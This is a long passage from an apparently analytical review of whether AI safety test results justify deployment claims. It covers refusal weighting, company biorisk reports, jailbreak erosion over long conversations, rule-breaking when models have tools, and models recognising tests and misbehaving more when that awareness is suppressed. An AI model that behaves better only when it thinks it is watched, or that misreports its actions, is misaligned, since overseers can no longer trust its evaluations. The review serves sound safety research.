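Bean and colleagues also work through one benchmark in detail, and here they do examine the step from score to claim. The benchmark, GSM8K, is a set of school mathematics problems, and they consider it a generally valid test of that subject. The GSM8K paper also presents it as useful for studying reasoning, and Bean and colleagues ask for more clarity where the interpretation stretches from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". If they had checked all 445 papers for this kind of stretching, the result would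 have been close to a count of the mismatch, at least for claims about ability.

Benchmark developers seem aware of the gap. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks in universities and companies, and found a disconnect between the benchmarks' intended uses and their usefulness for evaluating deployed systems. Five interviews are too few to establish what the field thinks, but they make it harder to blame the mismatch entirely on critics who misunderstand what benchmarks are for.

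### Weighting refusals by what people ask for

Yu and colleagues also tried to close part of the gap. A benchmark treats all categories of request as equally common, but the public doesn't send them equally often. They therefore propose multiplying the failure rate in each category by that category's share of real queries:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates came from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. A table in the paper's body swaps the refusal rates and results for violence with those for sexual content, but an appendix gives them correctly.

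| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Requests answered per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The model fails about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm. When we account for how often people ask about each, the difference in exposure grows to about a thousandfold.

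Yu and colleagues remark that the weighting preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a category but can fail for a total. In their appendix, Claude 3 Opus refused 84% of requests over the whole benchmark, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 71%. Opus refused more of the requests about self-harm, hate and violence, but fewer of those for sexual content (69% against 80%). Across the four weighted categories together, Opus would answer about 2,000 requests per 100,000 queries and Llama about 1,370. If the prevalences are right, a developer that chose between them on the overall refusal rate would have picked the model that answers more of these requests in use.

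The people whose conversations are in WildChat may make different requests than the users of another company's product. The formula also assumes that a model answers real requests in a category as often as it answers the benchmark's, which is one of the side-claims the chatbot's developer left out. It ignores severity too. Self-harm has the lowest weighted figure in the table, but one bad answer to a suicidal person may matter more than a thousand explicit stories.

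To include severity, the researchers estimated how much copyright infringement by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform in a year:

0.6% × 1% × 0.2% × 3.6 million × $31,591 ≈ $14,000

The first number is the model's failure rate on copyright items in HarmBench when testers used jailbreaks. The others are the share of queries that contain a jailbreak, the chance that an infringement leads to a legal claim, the number of queries in a year, and the average damages. Yu and colleagues round everything to powers of ten and get about $10,000. They don't offer this as a forecast, and it would be a poor one because two of the inputs are crude. The 1% for jailbreak queries covers jailbreaks on any topic, not only copyright, and the 0.2% for legal claims is the number of new US copyright lawsuits divided by the number of takedown notices sent to one database.

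Even so, the calculation shows what its answer depends on, which a refusal score can't do. The benchmark supplied one of five numbers, and anyone who doubts the answer can see which of the other four to investigate.

Another example in the same paper is about teenagers who talk to chatbots about suicide attempts. In the researchers' test, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic gave inadequate answers at the same rate, 12.5%. But in the survey they relied on, 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT and 3% used Claude, so they estimate about 46,200 inadequate conversations a month on ChatGPT and 2,300 on Claude. These estimates are illustrations that rest on several assumptions, and a language model graded the answers. They still show why two developers with identical scores might not be entitled to the same claim about keeping total harm within a limit.

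### Whether outsiders can check a claim

Reviewers of company documents have mostly asked whether a claim is verifiable. Mahule (2026), in *From Claims to Compliance*, collected 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and from 24 reports by HELM, the Stanford project behind the HELM Safety suite. The study rated each claim as well supported, unsubstantiated or somewhere between. Overall, 38.1% of claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

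Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims. Treating the 412 claims as independent would give almost exactly this interval, but they come from only 92 documents, and an author who documents one claim badly will probably do the same with the next. The real uncertainty is therefore likely to be larger. The result also depends on which model cards were sampled. Hugging Face hosts the work of hobbyists as well as large companies, and hobbyists' cards provide little evidence about how OpenAI or Google justifies a release.

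*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026), a smaller audit of more prominent developers, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. It found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of the claims using what the creators had released. The most common obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to what the testers had used. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept.

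Neither of these studies measured the mismatch between what the evidence shows and whether deployment is safe. An easily verified claim can still be the wrong one for judging deployment safety, and evidence that only the company can see may be the right kind.

| | The evidence bears on the claim | The evidence supports only a narrower claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can check it** | Published transcripts show that the chatbot refused 990 of 1,000 requests, and the developer claims only that | The developer offers the same transcripts as proof that the chatbot is safe to release |
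| **Outsiders cannot check it** | A secret study finds that the model gives novices little help with a weapon, and the developer claims that | The developer offers a secret refusal test as proof that the chatbot is safe to release |

An audit of verifiability sorts claims by the rows of this table, but a reader looking for *ignoratio elenchi* needs to sort them by the columns. The two are probably connected, because a developer that has to publish its method may become more careful about what it claims. But the 26.3% doesn't imply that the other 73.7% of safety claims go beyond their evidence, and some of the 26.3% may well do so once somebody cites them in support of a release.

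*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a position paper by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), separates descriptive claims, that a model achieved some score, from normative claims, that it is safe enough. They argue that normative claims matter most but are the hardest to reproduce. Their comparison rests on their own assessment of each type of claim, not on a count. It also lists a HarmBench pass rate as normative, although under the paper's own rule a pass rate is normative only when authors use it to argue for something like a deployment decision.

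Their remedy would require authors who can't show their evidence, even to confidential reviewers, to narrow their claims to what they can show. They could then no longer use those claims to justify a release. This would protect readers from conclusions they can't examine, but it would also penalise the secret study in the table's lower left corner, whose conclusion might be sound.

Other reviews have assessed companies' commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for sharing evaluation results with relevant parties, based on commitments in its safety framework. A company could keep all of those commitments and still share results that have little to do with how its product behaves in use.

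### Chemical and biological tests in three company reports

The largest developers' reports deserve closer reading because their models have the most dangerous potential abilities. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. The three reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed available.

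Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests. All three authors then settled the disagreements and sent their findings to the companies for objections. All three had also helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying. They found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, and that no report met the other seven. Coverage of individual tests was less complete. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while Google DeepMind's never met more than 5 of 19.

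Some omissions make a result hard to interpret. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. The organisation that made the test recommends a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In its own tests of that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI stated which version it had used, and it can hardly be blamed for not following a recommendation that came out after its report. But the report did not explain how the choice of version might affect the scores.

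None of the three reports gave concrete conditions under which its conclusion about the model's abilities would have been false. Of the missing criteria, this one matters most for the mismatch. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how the results would combine into a higher rating. A developer that states such conditions in effect states its bridging premise, because it tells readers how it gets from scores to risk. Without those conditions, readers can't tell whether the conclusion follows.

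Reed and colleagues partly defend developers, on the grounds that the science is young and a company may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together instead of fixing a pass mark in advance. They suggest publishing an indicative set of results that would signal more risk than expected, which the company could later revise. They also acknowledge that reasonable people might grade the reports differently, that three reports from one season may not represent the industry, and that reporting seems to have become more detailed over time. STREAM doesn't cover human uplift studies, which give more direct evidence about harm than benchmarks do, so a report could do badly on the standard and still contain good evidence from such studies.

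### Thresholds that the companies did not explain

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) read the same generation of reports and thought their results mostly didn't justify their conclusions.

| Developer and risk | Conclusion | Results | What the developer did not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Its models are on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help | o3 nearly saturated one test, and matched or substantially beat experts on three | Why these results mean that it hasn't crossed the line |
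| Google DeepMind, biology | Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't yet get people consistently or completely through the key stages | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | How people do on these tests, and what score would be dangerous |
| Anthropic, biology | Claude Sonnet 4 falls below the level that requires stronger safeguards | Various scores, many with a "threshold" | What most of the thresholds mean, and which tests decided the matter |
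| OpenAI, hacking | Its models don't do well enough on professional-level challenges | One system, Deep Research, solved 70% of them | How much would be enough |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | Its models lack dangerous abilities | Low scores | What its thresholds are |
| Anthropic, hacking | It has ruled out dangerous abilities | Claude Opus 4 generally did better than a model that had passed two of three simulated attacks | How it reached the conclusion |

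These are inability arguments, and a valid one needs the premise that any model with the dangerous ability would score above some threshold. Most of the conclusions in the table lack this premise. OpenAI's conclusion about biology is the weakest, because its results seem to suggest the opposite. A model that outperforms experts at troubleshooting laboratory work may still be of little use to a novice, who has to do the physical work, but OpenAI needed to make that argument.

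Reed and colleagues supplied the human scores that Google DeepMind had left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Without those scores, readers could see only that the model had improved on earlier Geminis. Anthropic similarly compared Sonnet 4 with its own Opus 4, repeatedly pointing out that Sonnet 4 was less capable. But Anthropic had said that Opus 4 might have dangerous abilities, so Sonnet 4 could be less capable and still be dangerous.

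Stein-Perlman accepts that Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest the conclusion, and objects only to the missing threshold. Some developers disclosed even less. He notes that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks but published no results.

His post is one critic's reading, with no second reader or scoring rules, and "mostly" is his judgement rather than a measured proportion. He also argues that the companies' elicitation was poor, so the scores understate the models' true abilities, but he admits that he cherry-picked the examples of this. A company could reply that it had explained its thresholds to people who needed to know. Reed and colleagues confirm that OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and that several developers share details of their tests with national AI institutes. This may well answer the suspicion that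 nobody had thought about thresholds, but it doesn't fix the published argument, which everybody else has to rely on.

### From "the model can't" to "the safeguards will hold"

During 2025 the largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, each said that their most powerful models might be able to give substantial help to extremists who want a biological weapon. They stopped arguing that the models couldn't give this help and argued instead that their safeguards would keep extremists from getting it.

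The earlier evidence was much better suited to the conclusion that a model might be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and that these benchmarks saturate rapidly, with uncertain implications for real risk. It still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its stronger precautions. These findings are consistent because saturated tests, although they can't show that a model is harmless, are a fair reason to stop assuming that it is.

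The new argument has two parts because an extremist could get the model's help in two ways. He could ask the product for it, in which case the companies rely on filters known as classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Or he could obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run a copy with no filters. With both routes included, the earlier formula for the yearly probability of a mass killing becomes roughly

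*N* × *a* × *u* + *s* × *v*

where *s* is the probability that somebody steals the weights in a given year and *v* is the probability that the stolen copy leads to such an event. An inability argument tries to show that *u* and *v* are tiny. A safeguard argument concedes that they may not be, and has to show that *a* and *s* are small enough to compensate.

How small *a* must be depends on numbers the developer may not have. If the illustrative limit is again one in ten million, there are 100 serious requests a year, and one answer in 10,000 would lead to a mass killing, then *a* must be below one in 100,000, even if the risk of theft is zero. Testers would need to run about 300,000 suitable prompts without a failure to support that at 95% confidence.

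The companies' stated reasons fall some way short of such figures. xAI said its models refuse almost all harmful requests even without filters, answering none of them by default and 1% when the tester used a jailbreak. This is nearly the same score as the imaginary chatbot's. Under the assumptions above, 1% would be a thousand times too high, so xAI's filters would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous answers the model gave. xAI said it had filters for biological and chemical weapons but didn't say how well they worked. Filters and refusals may also fail together, since someone skilled enough to trick the model is more likely than most people to trick the filter.

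Google DeepMind published almost nothing about how robust its classifiers were. Anthropic and OpenAI published more, including an outline of how their safeguards fit together and evidence from attempts to defeat them. This evidence is more relevant to deployment than a test of what the bare model knows, because it concerns something much closer to the product people use. It still requires a further claim that the people who attacked the safeguards in testing were as skilled and persistent as those who will attack them after release.

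The companies mostly stated conclusions about the theft of model weights. OpenAI said it had sufficiently minimised the risks. xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker. Google DeepMind said it had reached the security level its own framework recommended, which is useful only if that level is high enough. Anthropic described itself as highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals, but its standard excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic was right to state this exclusion, because readers can now see the limit of its claim. How much the exclusion matters depends on how many employees it covers and how easily a criminal could take over one of their accounts.

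By 2026 some reporting had improved. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy of April 2026 commits it to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to giving outside reviewers a private version. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview that month, readers had a technical report, an updated risk assessment and evaluations by two independent bodies. But key parts of the risk report were redacted, and tests of the model's abilities relied substantially on Anthropic's own methods, so outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

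## Experiments on whether tested behaviour carries over to realistic use

A developer that cites a test result to justify a release assumes that the model will behave in use much as it did in the test. Many reports rely on this assumption without stating it. Researchers can check it by keeping the model the same, making one condition of the test more like real use, and seeing whether the result changes. If it changes a lot, the assumption is false, at least for that model.

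The "realistic" condition in these experiments is nearly always another proxy. The persistent user is a second language model, the patient records are invented, and the virus is harmless. This weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. If a model stops refusing when a simulated user keeps asking, the developer can no longer assume that it would keep refusing a real one. But real users may try something that the simulated user didn't, so a model that keeps refusing in the experiment may still give in to them.

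### When the user asks again

The testers in the chatbot example made each request once. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) examines what happens when the user persists. The researchers tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on two harmful prompts, one seeking specialised medical advice and the other information about building a weapon. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the goal, and a separate program labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

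Depending on the model and prompt, 85% to 100% of first answers were safe. That share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth answer, and to between 15% and 44% by the 51st. Each figure covers only the answer at that point, so a conversation could count as safe at the 51st answer even if the model had given dangerous advice at the 20th. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe answer was therefore at least 56% to 85%, depending on the model and prompt.

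The model's answers might have become less safe because the simulated user got better at drawing out unsafe answers. Salmani and Lewis argue against this because the same program rated the user's own messages as generally becoming safer. But a mild message can still pursue a harmful goal. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of the pressure in it. That would require long harmless conversations that end with a harmful request. Because the experiment used only two prompts and no person checked the labels, it can't show how common the problem is.

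*TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users say that they intend to treat themselves. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe answer. If the rate had stayed at 26.4% and the turns were independent, about 60% of conversations would still have contained one. But the number of turns can't explain why the rate at a single turn more than doubled.

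Scores for answer quality also fall over a conversation, as refusals do. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses dialogues built from real patients' questions and scores the answers out of 100. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and every other model's score fell too. Patients' later questions may be harder than their first ones, so the drop may not mean that the models get worse as a conversation continues. The size of the drop matters more to a developer than its cause, because patients will ask those later questions anyway. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns.

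Single questions do better at ranking models. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* tested models on both single requests and conversations, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73 in its 2026 results. The model that came first on single requests came third in conversation, but another fell from third to eighth. *TAF-MED* reports a sharper reversal. One model gave fewer unsafe first answers than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its conversations that began safely later turned unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

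A single-question score is therefore fair evidence of which of two models will probably refuse more in conversation, but poor evidence of how often either will refuse, which a limit on harm depends on.

### When the model has tools

Companies increasingly sell models as agents that act through tools such as database queries and file editors. A developer that relies on chat tests for such a product assumes that the model won't do with tools what it refuses to discuss in text.

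In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests under several conditions, adding one change at a time. Refusal rates fell in all eight models, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
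| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% | 99.8% |
| Told that it is an agent, but given no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% | 98.1% |
| Given tools, but told to reply in text | 39.5% | 73.0% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Given tools and told to use them | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% | 79.4% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made no consistent difference. Refusals began to fall when the models were given tools, even if the instructions asked for a reply in text. The models still seem to have recognised the harm, because the researchers could detect it in their internal activity both with and without tools. With tools, a request had to register as more harmful before a model refused it.

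The scoring method changed at the same point as the behaviour. A language model judged the chat replies, while the researchers scored the tool conditions by checking whether the tested model had called the relevant tool. This could distort the comparison, though a model unable to produce a working call would presumably look safer under the second method, making the fall in safety seem smaller than it was.

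A change in percentage points also doesn't show how many times larger the risk becomes. The term *a* in the earlier formula for catastrophic harm, *N* × *a* × *u*, is the fraction of serious requests that the model helps with. For gpt-oss-20b, which had the best chat score of the eight models, that fraction rose from 0.2% to 20.6%, about a hundredfold. If *N* and *u* stayed the same, the yearly probability of catastrophic harm would rise by the same factor.

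In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026), two models followed every rule about financial transactions when they could only write text. When they were given tools and the same prompts and rules, they broke the rules in up to 85% of cases. The experiment used 1,500 generated scenarios and made no attempt to trick the models.

These studies compare separate runs, whereas Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked at words and actions within the same run. They gave six commercial models mock tools for handling sensitive data in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and asked them for things the rules forbade. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%.

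Most of Claude's lead came from the 74% of runs in which it used no tools. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden tools only 11% to 24% of the time. A developer could honestly report the 80% figure, but shouldn't expect it to hold in a product whose agent has to use tools to be useful.

Sometimes a model made a forbidden call and then refused in its reply. When the instructions encouraged tool use, this happened in 79% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 refused (211 of 266). Anyone who read only the replies would have counted all 266 runs as refusals. None of these replies contained personal data, so the model may have looked up a record, identified it as sensitive and withheld it. Refusing at that point would be reassuring if the tool only reads records, but too late if it exports them.

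The developer can partly control these results through instructions and software. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls 31% of the time under ordinary instructions, 73% when the instructions stressed caution, and 16% when they encouraged tool use. Software that blocked forbidden calls didn't stop the models from attempting them, but it cut leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points. So a claim could be true of a product with such software but false of the model alone. The developer would have to test the product with the instructions and software it will have in use.

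### How hard the testers try

Refusal tests can make a model look safer than it is because real users are more demanding than the test. Tests of dangerous abilities can also overstate safety, because the testers get less out of the model than an attacker would. An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability must therefore assume that a low score reflects the model's limits and not the testers' lack of effort.

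*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR on agent tasks, in which differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. The effect varies with the task, and newer models may need less help. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) sets out to test that idea by running the same models in different scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts. It also cites Ndzomga's comparison of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the models' ranking stable.

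This helps in judging which model is more capable, but not in making an inability argument, which depends on whether the absolute score falls below a threshold.

An earlier example in this account assumed that we knew what share of capable models would fail a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains how testers could find out. Let *q*₁ be the probability that their procedure brings out the dangerous behaviour in a model that has the ability, and *q*₀ the probability that it seems to do so in a model that lacks it. If the test finds nothing, the odds that the model lacks the ability go up by the factor

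(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)

With *q*₁ at 0.9 and *q*₀ at 0.85, the factor is only 1.5, so five independent tests that all find nothing multiply the odds by about 7.6. If *q*₀ were 0.1, a single test that found nothing would multiply them by 9. Repeating a test that gives similar results for both kinds of model adds evidence slowly. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the result of the last, has run only one trial for this purpose, because the attempts aren't independent.

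To estimate *q*₁, testers need to run the same procedure on a positive control, a model already known to have the ability, and see how often the ability shows. If it seldom does, failing to find the ability in a new model is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. This check takes few resources if the developer has an older model with the ability, and including it in a report would give readers a reason to accept the premise about effort.

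When safeguards make a model refuse to answer, it also scores badly on tests of what it knows. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should test models both before and after adding safeguards. They couldn't obtain versions without safeguards, so they measured chemical knowledge with questions harmless enough for the safeguarded models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests.

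OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on knowledge, between 70% and 75%, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Models with similar knowledge scores can therefore comply at very different rates, so neither test can replace the other. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests but scored only 45% on knowledge, so an attacker who got past its safeguards would have gained less. These models are now old, so the comparison illustrates the method better than it describes current products.

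### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use if it can tell the two apart. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The model labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The giveaways were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

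A model that can answer this question may never consider it unless asked. In the same study, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment in 26.8% of tests for scheming, 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks, none of the capability tests, and 0.018% of real conversations.

A model's silence about being tested isn't good evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of each of six open-weight models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers gave one (correlations below 0.19).

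Some of this apparent awareness may only be sensitivity to layout. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the format of a prompt separately from its context. Under these conditions, the best open model scored only 0.622 at detecting tests, where 0.5 is chance, and several others did no better than chance. Sensitivity to layout can still distort a test's results. If a model refuses more readily when a request is laid out like a benchmark item, its score will be too high whether or not it detects the test.

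Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is harder to establish. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reports that models took more covert harmful actions when experimenters removed the models' awareness of being tested, and fewer when they added it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, whose researchers suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by steering (changing a model's internal activity while it runs). In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave.

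The model may have been behaving better because it thought it was being tested, but the steering that removes this awareness might also weaken refusal directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found neurons whose activity changed when a model wrote that it was being tested, then held 5,000 of them at their usual level. The share of answers containing such statements fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 1.4% or less.

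Refusals also fell in QwQ-32B, one of the models, even in answers where it had never mentioned a test. The loss of written statements about being in a test explained only 4% to 10% of that drop. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, since refusals recovered by roughly that much when the researchers preserved this contribution and suppressed the rest. A developer therefore can't assume that a steered model's refusal rate is the rate to expect after release.

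The effect may not always run in the same direction. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) distinguishes cases where a model treats a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions from cases where it treats the prompt as a test of its limits. Qwen3-32B's rate of compliance with harmful requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher in the first case. A test that a model treats as a test of instruction-following could therefore make it look more dangerous than it is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites earlier steering experiments in which the size and direction of the effect varied across models.

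This evidence undermines the premise that a model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, but it doesn't show how much to adjust a test score. METR's doubts about alignment tests concern the same premise. Making tests harder to recognise is more promising, and evaluators can do this by using real conversations.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

So far, the proxies have mostly made models look safer than they were, but tests of biological knowledge may have made them look more dangerous. Some readers took the expert-level scores of models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to mean that these models could help a novice make a biological weapon. That follows only if a model that does well on written tests also makes a beginner much better at laboratory work.

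Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this premise in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial run by the research organisation Active Site. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six participants could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

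The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

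Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. The researchers planned the trial expecting completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so if the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be as high as about 17%.

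Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers decided to combine the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

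In spring 2025, OpenAI concluded that its models weren't yet giving novices meaningful help. The result supports that conclusion better than OpenAI's own report did, because it suggests why a model can score highly without helping novices much. Participants did much worse than expected at assembling DNA and producing the virus. For DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and a novice may not know enough to notice. So OpenAI's conclusion may have been roughly right, although its published argument was poor.

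The trial does not prove safety. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to do the work from beginning to end. They warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill with them keep improving. Trained biologists might also get more from a model than beginners do. Even a precise estimate of how much a model helps with laboratory tasks would not be enough to calculate *u*, the probability that an answer leads to a mass killing, which also depends on who would try and what else could stop them.

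A study done entirely on computers gave a different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight biology benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. A benchmark score thus seems to predict fairly well that a model will help beginners with questions on a screen, but not how much of the model's ability they will manage to use. Physical laboratory work is the obvious candidate for explaining why the two studies' results differ, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole contrast to it.

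### Replaying real conversations

Unlike most researchers, Williams and colleagues checked their predictions about a new model against its behaviour after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Once the new model was in use, the researchers applied the same grading to its real conversations.

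The predicted and actual rates agreed closely across three releases, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that agreement is easy to achieve, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Predicting changes in the rates is harder. The researchers compared the replayed conversations with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the categories where a comparison was possible. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts did so in seven, which is about what guessing would achieve.

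Williams and colleagues fixed their replay-based predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked just as well, because many rates barely changed. Replaying was more accurate for eight of the 11 rates that changed substantially. The worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

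This is the best evidence here that what a developer measures before release can hold afterwards. It supports the premise that a model's replies to earlier conversations resemble its replies to later ones. The data excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. An AI grader also judged misbehaviour on both sides of the comparison, so a fault it always missed would appear in neither. Replaying also can't reliably reveal very rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

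Researchers without access to OpenAI's conversations can use WildChat, the public collection that supplied the prevalence figures for weighting refusal rates. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of its conversations with five OpenAI models. Although the collection was two to three years old, the predicted rates of misalignment were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average. This gives some support to using WildChat as a stand-in for what people ask today.

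The support doesn't extend to agents. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents' work, such as misreporting what the model has done, the errors were about 37 times as large. WildChat contains mostly short chats, and an agent's behaviour depends on files, programs and websites that a transcript doesn't preserve. Williams and colleagues have tried to fill this gap by using a language model to simulate the tools. They tested the simulation by asking a judge to pick the real run from a pair. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time, and 49.5% of the time once the simulator also had the original code, records of earlier tool calls and other aids. The judge was then doing no better than chance, though a more capable model might still tell the two apart.

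## External reviews of published safety arguments

Experiments can show that a bridging premise is false for some models, but they can't show whether a particular company's argument depends on it. Finding that out requires a close reading of the argument, and an outsider has less reason than the company to want the argument to succeed. In spring 2026, METR published a review of part of an Anthropic report on catastrophic risk, and a team of six published a review of a Google DeepMind safety case. Both developers had drawn conclusions about risk from evidence that better supported narrower claims.

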